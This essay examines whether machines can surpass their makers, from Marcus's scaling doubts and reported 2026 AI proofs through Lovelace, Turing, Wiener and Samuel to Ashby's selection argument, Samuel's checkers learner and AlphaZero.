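Marcus gave several reasons to expect trouble. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models got steadily better at predicting words as they grew and trained on more data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Marcus objected that these were only observations, like Moore's law, and might not last, and that predicting words was not the same as understanding them. Larger models were already improving less on truthfulness and common sense. When he and a colleague described someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the language model GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. In a 2021 contest at the video game NetHack, the best program based on explicit symbols and rules outscored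 the best deep-learning entry three to one.

Marcus wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and did not claim that no machine could think. He wrote that the growing interest in hybrid systems had made him optimistic about AI for the first time in 40 years.

The essay doesn't say when progress would stop or at what level of ability. Its claim about pure deep learning would be false if a network without symbolic parts reasoned reliably across many subjects. But Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined networks with a search through possible moves. By that standard, a language model that runs programs or sends its proofs to a checker is also a hybrid, so the strongest systems of 2026 barely test the claim. They do disprove a broader reading of the title, that AI was about to stop improving.

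Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. This version of the claim is harder to refute because there is no agreed test for AGI. Marcus has tried to supply one through public bets. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered Elon Musk a bet whose tests included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, answering questions about novels, and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.

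In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a more complete version in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* It lists ten tasks, none of them physical, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's chance of succeeding is above 91%. To prevent some disputes, the terms specify details such as how many papers AI must handle correctly, 20 out of 20, in the task of turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The deadline is more than a year away, so the bet remains open.

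### The plateau and the supply of text

In late 2024 the argument shifted to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at a conference that pre-training as researchers knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. In February 2025 Fortune published a commentary by Marcus under a headline that said pure scaling had "failed to produce AGI".

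A company could refute the claim of a plateau only by scaling up a model's pre-training, changing nothing else, and getting gains as large as before. Companies seldom publish such a comparison, and by then they were also improving models in other ways, for example by training them to reason at length before answering. The gains from pre-training may therefore have slowed while the models kept getting better.

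AI models did get better. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields, on which the best model at the time scored 8%. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, which used tools, so not all of the gain came from the model alone. The gain still rules out the broader conclusion that AI would level off when pre-training did.

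In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI predicted that language models would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the estimate, expecting models to use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The forecast would be wrong if developers were still finding large amounts of new human text after 2032. A shortage of human text would limit what a model can do only if the model learned from nothing else.

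Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, also cite this shortage. They warn that models trained on other models' output would amplify errors.

### Critics who reject the comparison

Celeste Rodriguez Louro, a linguist, and Jennifer Rodger, a biologist, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and that comparing it with a machine's test scores is a category error. If they are right, no score could show whether AI had surpassed people. Measurements could refute a forecast of a ceiling, but they can't refute this argument because it is about what to measure.

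Their article also makes claims that we can check, such as that AI systems do not cooperate and "process information in isolation". But Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If they all ran throughout, that amounts to about a century of work by one agent. The critics could reply that real cooperation requires awareness and shared values, but that objection would no longer be about what the systems can achieve.

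In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), academics Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object to the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They write that AI already vastly exceeds people at some tasks but fails at others that any child can do. They also argue that current models cannot make themselves smarter, because a finished model's internal settings are fixed and it learns nothing from what it does. A more capable version requires another training run, which people have to start.

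Riemer and Peter say that this describes today's systems. A later model that updated itself while in use would make their description out of date, but it would not show that they were wrong in July 2026. Fixed settings are an engineering limit and don't prevent the next model from being better than the last.

### The mathematics of 2026

Famous open problems make good tests of a ceiling, because people choose them long before anyone knows what a machine will do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

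OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit and says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force.

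On 20 November Alpöge also announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The title mocks a 2021 description of language models as parrots that repeat text without understanding it. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away.

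Professional-looking forecasts did no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean community has verified the proof, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that as late as the week before, forecasters had expected a solution in 2035. That forecast was nine years too pessimistic, though it predicted a date rather than a limit on what AI could do.

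These results settle the older claims about what machines cannot do. Armer's critic had asked for a proof that no mathematician had found, and machines have now produced several. People still disagree about what the proofs show. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment we realized AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone.

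Marcus's objection about independence is reasonable for this proof, because the comparison is between a mathematician with AI and mathematicians without it. The proof alone therefore does not establish that the machine is the better mathematician, though it shows that the models contributed something people had lacked for 167 years.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. The Riemann proof gives very little insight. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This is a serious complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians. But the difficulty of reading the proof doesn't make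 the hypothesis any less true, and the forecasts were about whether machines could establish such results.

The main disagreement is now about how widely the methods will apply to other tasks. Yudkowsky expects them to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that they might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean that would not work outside fields where a computer can check the answers. Both accept that the methods work where answers can be checked, so tasks without a reliable check are the better test of who is right.

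### What the strongest models still get wrong

Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people but that some AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Small error rates add up in this way, since a system with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time.

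Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text. These results partly support Riemer and Peter's remark about tasks that any child can do, although the best models now get only a few percent of such questions wrong on the first attempt.

Models do much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by five percentage points, so even 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two newer models scored close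 to chance and a third scored below it.

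## The argument that a machine cannot exceed its maker

A machine that does a supposedly impossible task refutes the forecaster who called it impossible. The maker argument is harder to settle this way, because its defenders usually hold it as a matter of logic. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever a machine does comes from its instructions.
2. The instructions come from its maker.
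3. Nothing can give what it does not have.
4. So the machine cannot exceed its maker.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the words keep the same meaning throughout. It also fits everyday experience. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, points out that puppets can't breathe and statues don't reproduce. Most things people make lack most of their makers' abilities, so it is natural to ask where a machine would get more intelligence than its maker has.

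### Descartes and the third premise

René Descartes gave the third premise its best-known form in 1641. In the third of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, he wrote that there must be at least "as much reality in the efficient and total cause as in its effect". The efficient cause of a thing is whatever brings it about. Heat, he argued, can only come from something at least as perfect as heat. He applied the same principle to his idea of an infinite being, which he thought a finite person could not have produced alone, and concluded that God exists and had given him the idea.

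By "reality" Descartes meant a degree of being, not of skill. An infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than its properties, such as its shape. A chess beginner, a grandmaster and a computer are all finite substances, so this scale does not rule out a beginner building a computer that plays like a grandmaster.

Descartes's principle also concerns the *total* cause of an effect, and a programmer is only part of the total cause of a chess program. The rest includes the processor, the mathematicians who worked out how to search through moves, and any games the program learns from. Even if the principle is true, it would limit the program only to what all these causes contain together, which may be far more than the programmer alone has.

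Descartes also allowed that a cause may have properties superior to those of its effect, rather than the same ones. He needed an exception like this because rubbing two cold sticks together makes them hot. But if a cause can lack the property it produces, a maker's lack of some ability does not show that the machine must lack it too.

### What Lovelace claimed

People usually trace the first premise to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes. In Note G, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", so it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths.

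Lovelace was writing about one machine and wanted to prevent exaggerated hopes for it. She also warned that people who overrate an invention tend to undervalue it once it disappoints them.

Lovelace argued in Note F that the engine could outperform its makers at calculation. Nobody has to work out a formula before the engine does, she wrote, as long as somebody knows the steps. Her example was a set of about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the moon's motion. Three astronomers had calculated them, but their results disagreed on the signs of 14 and agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to eliminate mistakes in carrying out the calculations.

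Lovelace's longest example, in Note G, was a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Twenty-five operation cards would be enough to calculate as many of them as anyone wanted. Whoever prepared the cards would supply the method but would not need to know the numbers. In Note A, she also suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use.

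In Lovelace's account, people must know the method, but they don't need to know the results or be able to produce them reliably. Her sentence supports the maker argument only if knowing a method makes a person at least as good at the task as the machine that carries it out, and her example of the moon contradicts that assumption.

### Turing's replies

Alan Turing (1950) answered what he called Lady Lovelace's objection in several ways. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines of her time and had not ruled out others that could learn. He added that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could have imitated any other digital computer, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. If any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

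Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who could be sure that their own original work had not simply come from their education or from well-known general principles. His reply shows that a strict enough definition of originality would exclude people as well, though it doesn't show that a machine can be original.

Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him. This is weak evidence that a machine can exceed its maker, because by his own account the surprise often came from careless calculation and forgotten assumptions. Mistakes like these can make even a simple device behave unexpectedly.

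Turing's explanation of why people expect no surprises from machines is much stronger. He thought they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. But a programmer can write a few lines that find the millionth prime number without knowing that it is 15,485,863. The answer follows entirely from the instructions, yet the programmer learns it by running the program.

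Turing's last reply concerned machines that learn. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion binary digits of storage to perform satisfactorily in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to fill that storage. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and teach it. The teacher would often be "largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine.

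Turing explained that a learning machine can change some of its rules while still following fixed ones. The fixed rules govern how it changes other, temporary rules, much as a constitution governs how a country changes its laws. The person who wrote the fixed rules may never have seen the temporary ones.

Turing was less sure how far such a machine could go. He compared most minds to a pile of uranium below the critical size, where each incoming neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing, much as one idea can lead a person to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be like the larger pile, but offered no proof that it could. He called this comparison and another "recitations tending to produce belief".

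### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ten years later, *Science* published two opposite views of the same kind of machine. In May 1960, Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main evidence was the learning checkers program, which could clearly beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

As Wiener described it, such a program scores each possible move by factors the programmer has chosen, such as the pieces it would win or lose and how freely the remaining pieces could move. From time to time it stops playing and reviews past games to work out which weighting of the factors best fits the games it won. Wiener acknowledged that these programs were clumsy at finishing off opponents, because most of them used one strategy for the whole game.

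He also conceded that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does. But they may need years or even generations, and by then it may be too late to act on what they have learned.

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known of these checkers programs, so Wiener was using Samuel's work to argue against Samuel's view. Samuel replied that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless the machine malfunctions, according to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes a phrase that those extracts omit, in which Samuel contradicts Wiener by name.

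Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Four years later Samuel made a stronger claim, which offered a reason why a machine could not exceed its maker. Burck quotes him as saying that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take a "higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine is meant to imitate. Samuel attributed his own losses to the machine at checkers to its perfect memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

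There is some truth in this. Samuel understood how a program could learn checkers, and the program did not. But that understanding made him better at designing programs, not at playing checkers. A running coach may understand training better than anyone on the team and still be slower than all of them. Samuel could reply that the designer keeps the more important skill, but that depends on what machines can learn to design, which the premises do not settle. In Yang's dissertation, language models searched for better ways to train other models, and on one such task they narrowly beat the best student in a graduate class.

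### The obedient slave

Paul Armer's catalog of objections to intelligent machines included the "obedient slave" argument that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. A critic can accept this premise and still think a machine can exceed its maker, because a programmer can tell a computer to learn. A machine ordered to "adjust your weights to fit the games you win" will end up with weights that its programmer never chose. Lovelace's sentence also remains literally true, since programmers know how to order a machine to learn, but it is no longer much of a guide to what the machine will be able to do afterward.

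Wiener had doubts about the comparison. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He thought many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their less intelligent Roman owners.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon applied the argument to people. According to Burck, they held that a person is no less determined than a computer. In their view, genes supply the first program, and everything later depends on how the person absorbs experience. If the obedient slave argument were right, a physicist could do only what genes, parents and teachers had put in, and no student could surpass a teacher. Newell and Simon in effect accepted the second of Samuel's alternatives, that people are as mechanical as machines. Someone who disagrees can still reject the maker argument, because Turing's example of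 unforeseen consequences doesn't depend on any view about human will.

### Two meanings of "put in"

Wiener and Samuel could draw opposite conclusions from one checkers program because "put in" has two meanings. It can refer to whatever the maker causes the machine to do, or to whatever the maker knows and has mastered. Samuel caused his program's moves, since he wrote the rules that led to them. He had not mastered those moves, or he would not have kept losing to them. The premises fare differently under the two meanings:

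| Premise | If "put in" means "caused by" | If it means "known and mastered by" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What a machine does comes from its instructions | Roughly true, though its data also matter | False, because nobody has worked out everything that follows from the instructions |
| 2. The instructions come from the maker | Roughly true, at least indirectly | False for any rules or weights that the machine finds by learning |
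| 3. Nothing can give what it does not have | False, since causes often lack what they produce | True, because nobody can pass on knowledge they lack |

At least one premise is false under either meaning. The argument is persuasive because people tend to accept the first two premises in the sense of causing and the third in the sense of knowing. The conclusion follows only if every premise is about knowing, but defenders' evidence, such as the fact that somebody wrote every line of the program, only supports the premises in the sense of causing.

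A defender can avoid the ambiguity by limiting the argument to machines whose makers know every answer in advance, such as a printed multiplication table. The argument works for the table, except that the table's memory is perfect, but it does not work even for Lovelace's twenty-five cards.

### A maker that knows nothing

Evolution is a more radical counterexample to the third premise. Before Charles Darwin, the standard view was that complicated, well-fitted things need an intelligent maker. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts the most famous version of this argument, in which William Paley inferred that God made living things, just as one would infer a watchmaker from a watch. On Darwin's account, natural selection, a process without any knowledge, produced eyes, wings and human brains.

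Robert Mackenzie Beverley, one of Darwin's critics, complained in *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867) that according to Darwin, nobody has to know how to make a perfect machine in order to make one. Beverley published the book anonymously. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* calls him a poet and controversialist who also attacked the church and Cambridge University. Modern writers often give his name as Robert Beverley MacKenzie and date the book to 1868.

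The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the passage well known. He thought Beverley had described Darwin's idea accurately and was wrong only in finding it absurd. Dennett compared Darwin's idea to Turing's idea that a computer can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In both cases, a process produces a skill without understanding it.

A believer in Paley's argument can reply that a greater intelligence is responsible for evolution. Kelly describes this view, in which human intelligence only passes on something from a higher source. But this reply doesn't show that a machine cannot exceed its maker. If people can receive intelligence from a source above their parents, a machine might receive it from a source above its programmers, and the programmers' own intelligence would again not limit the machine's.

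Evolution refutes the general principle that nothing can produce something more intelligent than itself, but it does not establish that people can do so. Kelly accepts about four billion years of evidence that lesser things produce greater ones, but doubts that we can infer much from it about human designers. A frog could not design a mind better than a frog's, and a chimpanzee probably could not design one better than its own. Perhaps people are also below the necessary threshold, and can only imagine a greater mind.

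This is a reasonable doubt, though it is weaker than the maker argument because it makes human failure possible but not necessary. Kelly also saw little evidence of success at the time. He discounted Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov because Kasparov was rattled by a move he thought a human had made. Chess programs have since become far better than any human player, so for chess at least, humans were able to reach the threshold.

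### One brain or a civilization

In 2017, François Chollet, then an artificial intelligence researcher at Google, published a version of the maker argument based on experience instead of logic. He observed that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own, and concluded that one brain working alone cannot do it.

The number of people makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Almost everyone in history lived before computers existed, so most of those billions of people could not have tried. Airliners exist even though no single person has designed a modern one from scratch, including its engines, alloys and electronics. The observation may therefore reflect how little anyone can do alone rather than a special difficulty with intelligence.

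Chollet thought civilization as a whole might build superhuman machines by accumulating knowledge and tools over a long time. He was arguing against an "intelligence explosion", in which an artificial intelligence designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass people. He reasoned that a superhuman machine would also be a single brain, and so would be no more able to design its own superior than a person is.

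The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied on his blog that December. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. But he argued that people have made great progress in the 200,000 years since our species appeared, and that a larger, faster simulated population of average people would speed up discovery. Chollet's comparison with a single brain therefore does not settle what machines could do, since many can run at once. OpenAI, for example, recently used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

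Barak also disagreed with Chollet about the pace of science. He thought it had been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make the next. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expected people to keep advancing by improving their tools, without needing to simulate a population of geniuses.

Much of this disagreement depends on who counts as the maker. Chollet's observation is probably right about a single person, but that hardly matters, because nobody builds a modern AI system alone. It gives no reason to expect a ceiling if the maker is a civilization, since he allowed that a civilization could build something more intelligent than any of its members. A machine could still fall short of the whole civilization, which knows much more than any one person. But the maker argument cannot establish that it will, because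 a civilization can produce things that none of its members has mastered, just as Samuel produced something he had not mastered himself.

### A defense from data

Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, defends a version of the argument in which a machine is limited by its data rather than its maker. Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019) cites the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. Holloway infers that an AI system can improve only by taking in more data. He then argues that processor speed limits how much data it can take in, and that processors will stop improving when transistors can't get any smaller. He concludes that "peak AI" will follow, perhaps soon.

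Whatever the theorem implies about learning, Holloway's version drops the second premise. A system's data can include measurements, recordings and game results that none of its makers has studied, so a limit set by the data is not a limit set by the makers' knowledge. His conclusion is also narrower than the maker argument's, since he denies only that AI can improve itself without limit. AI could still pass human ability before it stops improving. He gave no date for the peak, but AI has improved greatly in the seven years since 2019, so the peak was not close then.

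### Will, understanding and performance

Of the two claims in Samuel's reply to Wiener, the criticisms above affect only the claim that a machine can't outperform its maker, which is false for checkers, as he knew well. His other claim, that a machine has no will of its own, could still be true, because a program can win at chess without wanting to.

Samuel himself had high expectations of machines but firmly believed that people remained responsible for what machines did. In a draft review of an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) expected computers to enter many fields that Wiener had once considered closed to them. He wrote that chips with a million circuit elements were on the way and that computers were already a million times faster than the brain. But he thought that Wiener's later fears bordered on paranoia, and he accused people who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's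 failings".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether machine intelligence can reach or pass the human level. Someone who denies that machines can think can still accept that they get better results than people, and a machine that can think might still think less well than people do.

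Some of Lovelace's modern supporters focus mainly on these other claims. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* sides with her against Turing and objects to the way people talk about computers. It quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1887 called reasoning machines "destitute of all originality" and initiative, and said they could not find problems for themselves. The article takes Turing to have suggested that we can order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers we can't predict. That would be a poor definition of originality, because a machine that printed random digits would meet it. But Turing wrote that intelligent behavior departs only slightly from the disciplined behavior of a calculation, and does not become random.

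Peirce's remark about initiative is partly a claim about performance, so researchers can test it. They could let a machine choose its own questions and have experts compare them with questions that people chose, without knowing which were which. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the matter, since people chose the problem and guided the models.

Wiener thought that a machine without a will could still get out of control, although people sometimes find its lack of will reassuring. His example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked for, but it may fill the warehouse with unsalable bottles and bankrupt the owner, who finds out six months too late that production should have stopped.

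## How a machine can outplay its designer: variation and selection

Designers cannot write down better rules for playing chess than the ones they know, so a machine that beats its designer by better judgment must get better rules from somewhere else. In March 1952, W. Ross Ashby explained how this could happen at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on control and communication in machines and living things.

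Ashby excluded machines that win by calculating further ahead than their designers. If the designer can look three moves ahead, the machine may look no further. Neither can see the end of the game, so both have to judge which positions are promising, and the machine can outplay its designer only by judging better.

### Random rules and the results of games

Ashby's machine would take its rules for judging positions from a random source and play games with them, keeping the rules if they did well and changing them if they did badly. Most random rules are terrible, but rules survive by winning games, whether or not the designer would have thought of them.

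Two engineers at the meeting, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do just as well. They were largely right, but their objection does not show that a machine cannot exceed its maker. A random source contains no information about chess and only supplies candidates. The information comes from the results of the games, which depend on the rules of chess and on the opponent. A machine that tried candidates in a fixed order would learn from the same results and could also end up with rules its designer never knew.

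The order in which a machine tries settings can still matter in practice. Suppose its rules depend on 1,000 on/off switches, and it picks a new setting for each game by counting upward in binary. In its first million games it would change only the last 20 switches, whereas random settings would vary all of them from the start. A better fixed order would also avoid this problem, so chance is convenient but not essential.

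Ashby published the argument that year as "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers, he concluded that a machine can show more design than its designer put in if it can use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then its builder together with the environment that taught it, and the maker argument leaves out this second source.

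### Amplifying selection

Ashby extended the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), which the same chapter reprints. He argued that solving a problem means selecting an answer from all the possible ones. It is easy to produce possibilities but hard to pick out the right one. By Ashby's calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimeter of air spell out any given equation of 13 symbols, in a suitable code, over 100,000 times a second.

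He measured selection in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options. In his example, a man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and makes a one-bit selection by choosing Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The man's small selection has led to a much larger one. In the same way, a designer can choose a test and leave a machine to apply it to far more candidates than the designer could consider.

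The extra bits came from the directory, however, since the secretary could not have found the number without it. A learning machine gets its extra bits from the results of trials.

Ashby called the maker argument "clearly plausible" and answered it with a comparison. A medieval engineer might have said that no machine could amplify a man's power, because no machine gives out more work than he puts in. But a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a factory running, because most of the energy comes from the coal.

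Ashby had also built a small device that worked by selection, the Homeostat. Whenever any of its four needles strayed from the center, it tried new internal settings until all four settled again. The settings came from a random collection of about 300,000 combinations, and singling out one of them takes about 18 bits of information. Ashby did not know in advance which ones would work.

### How much a thousand games could teach

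The result of a game that ends in a win or a loss carries at most one bit of information. In principle, 1,000 results could therefore single out one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) possible settings of the 1,000 switches. The designer would only have to build the switches and a way to tell who won, and nobody would need to know the best setting or even to have considered it.

Real learning is far less efficient. To gain a full bit from every game, a learner would need each result to rule out half of the remaining settings. But a game tests one setting at a time, and a loss may give almost no information about the others. An expected result also carries little information. If a beginner loses 99 games in 100, each result carries only about 0.08 bits on average.

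The number of tries needed to open a combination lock depends on the feedback it gives. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right one. But if the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, a thief needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 40. Ashby considered this kind of shortcut the most powerful of all. In his example, a problem has 1,000 parts with 100 possible values each. Testing every combination would take unimaginably long, but testing the parts separately would take 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second.

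Luck also reduces how much each game reveals about a switch. If turning a switch on raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, distinguishing this gain from chance with reasonable confidence takes roughly 10,000 games. Settling all 1,000 switches this way would take ten million games, so each game would contribute about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information. Playing ten million games is slow for a person but feasible for a computer.

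### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat him, was an early working example of selection. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) put the learning time at 8 or 10 hours of play. He gave the program the rules, a goal, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

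The program searched between three and 20 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of the features. To learn, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta kept its weights fixed for each game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. The program treated three losses by Alpha as a sign that its learning had gone wrong, and set Alpha's largest weight to zero. In later tests, Alpha had to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights, which reduced the effect of a single lucky win.

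Alpha learned during a game by comparing its earlier score for a position with the score it got later by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favor. A game averaged 68 moves, and about 20 of them led to a change, so each game provided much more information to learn from than its final result alone.

The program used 16 features at a time and kept 22 more in reserve. When a feature repeatedly proved the least useful, the program moved it to the end of the reserve list and replaced it with the next feature on that list. This supports Bigelow and Wiesner, since the program found better rules by working through a list in order.

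In the first series of 28 games, Alpha's play improved erratically from "extremely poor" to what people called better than average. Beta's bad moves often misled Alpha, which tended to credit a spectacular move rather than the quiet ones that had made it possible. By the end of the series, Alpha still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

Samuel's losses to his program do not strictly answer Ashby's question, because the program could look much further ahead than he could. The program's improvement during training is better evidence. Faster calculation cannot explain it, because the program ran on the same machine throughout and mainly changed how it judged positions.

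### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and IBM's research newsletter called him one of the nation's foremost players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, who checked the game with Chinook, his own much stronger program. Nealey did not win even his state's championship until 1966.

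Chinook rated the game a draw until Nealey's 16th move, which left his back row unguarded and gave the program a king. The program later made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. He nevertheless wrote that the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep".

In a rematch of six games by mail, Nealey won one and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, acknowledged that the program still could not outplay masters. But by then many people believed that computers had solved checkers, and according to Schaeffer, researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

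Samuel became more critical of his own method. In a 1980 draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he wrote that even players below master level had found the program's weaknesses and led it into positions it played very badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of the method's merit. The Nealey game was therefore poor evidence that the program could play like an expert. But a program can lose to a champion and still beat its author, so this does not undermine Samuel's earlier claim.

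### AlphaZero

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero applied selection on a far larger scale. It started with the rules of each game it played, but no human games or strategies, and a neural network with random settings (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). For any position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and the program used these estimates to guide its search through possible moves.

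AlphaZero played both sides of every game, and the rules determined the result. It then adjusted its neural network to predict the results better and to favor the moves that its search had preferred. The improved network played the next games. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 specialized chips. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would need about 200 lifetimes to play as many.

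In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, a champion program that judged positions by features human experts had designed. In the first match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a match of 1,000 games in which the program won 155, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero was clearly stronger, but it took only 57% of the points. It also won 91.2% of its games of shogi, or Japanese chess, against a champion program, and 61% of its Go games against DeepMind's previous program.

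These matches come closer to Ashby's test than Samuel's games did. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, so it did not win by looking at more positions. But its network did much more calculation per position, so the two programs did not have equal resources. AlphaZero's advantage over people was still partly one of quantity.

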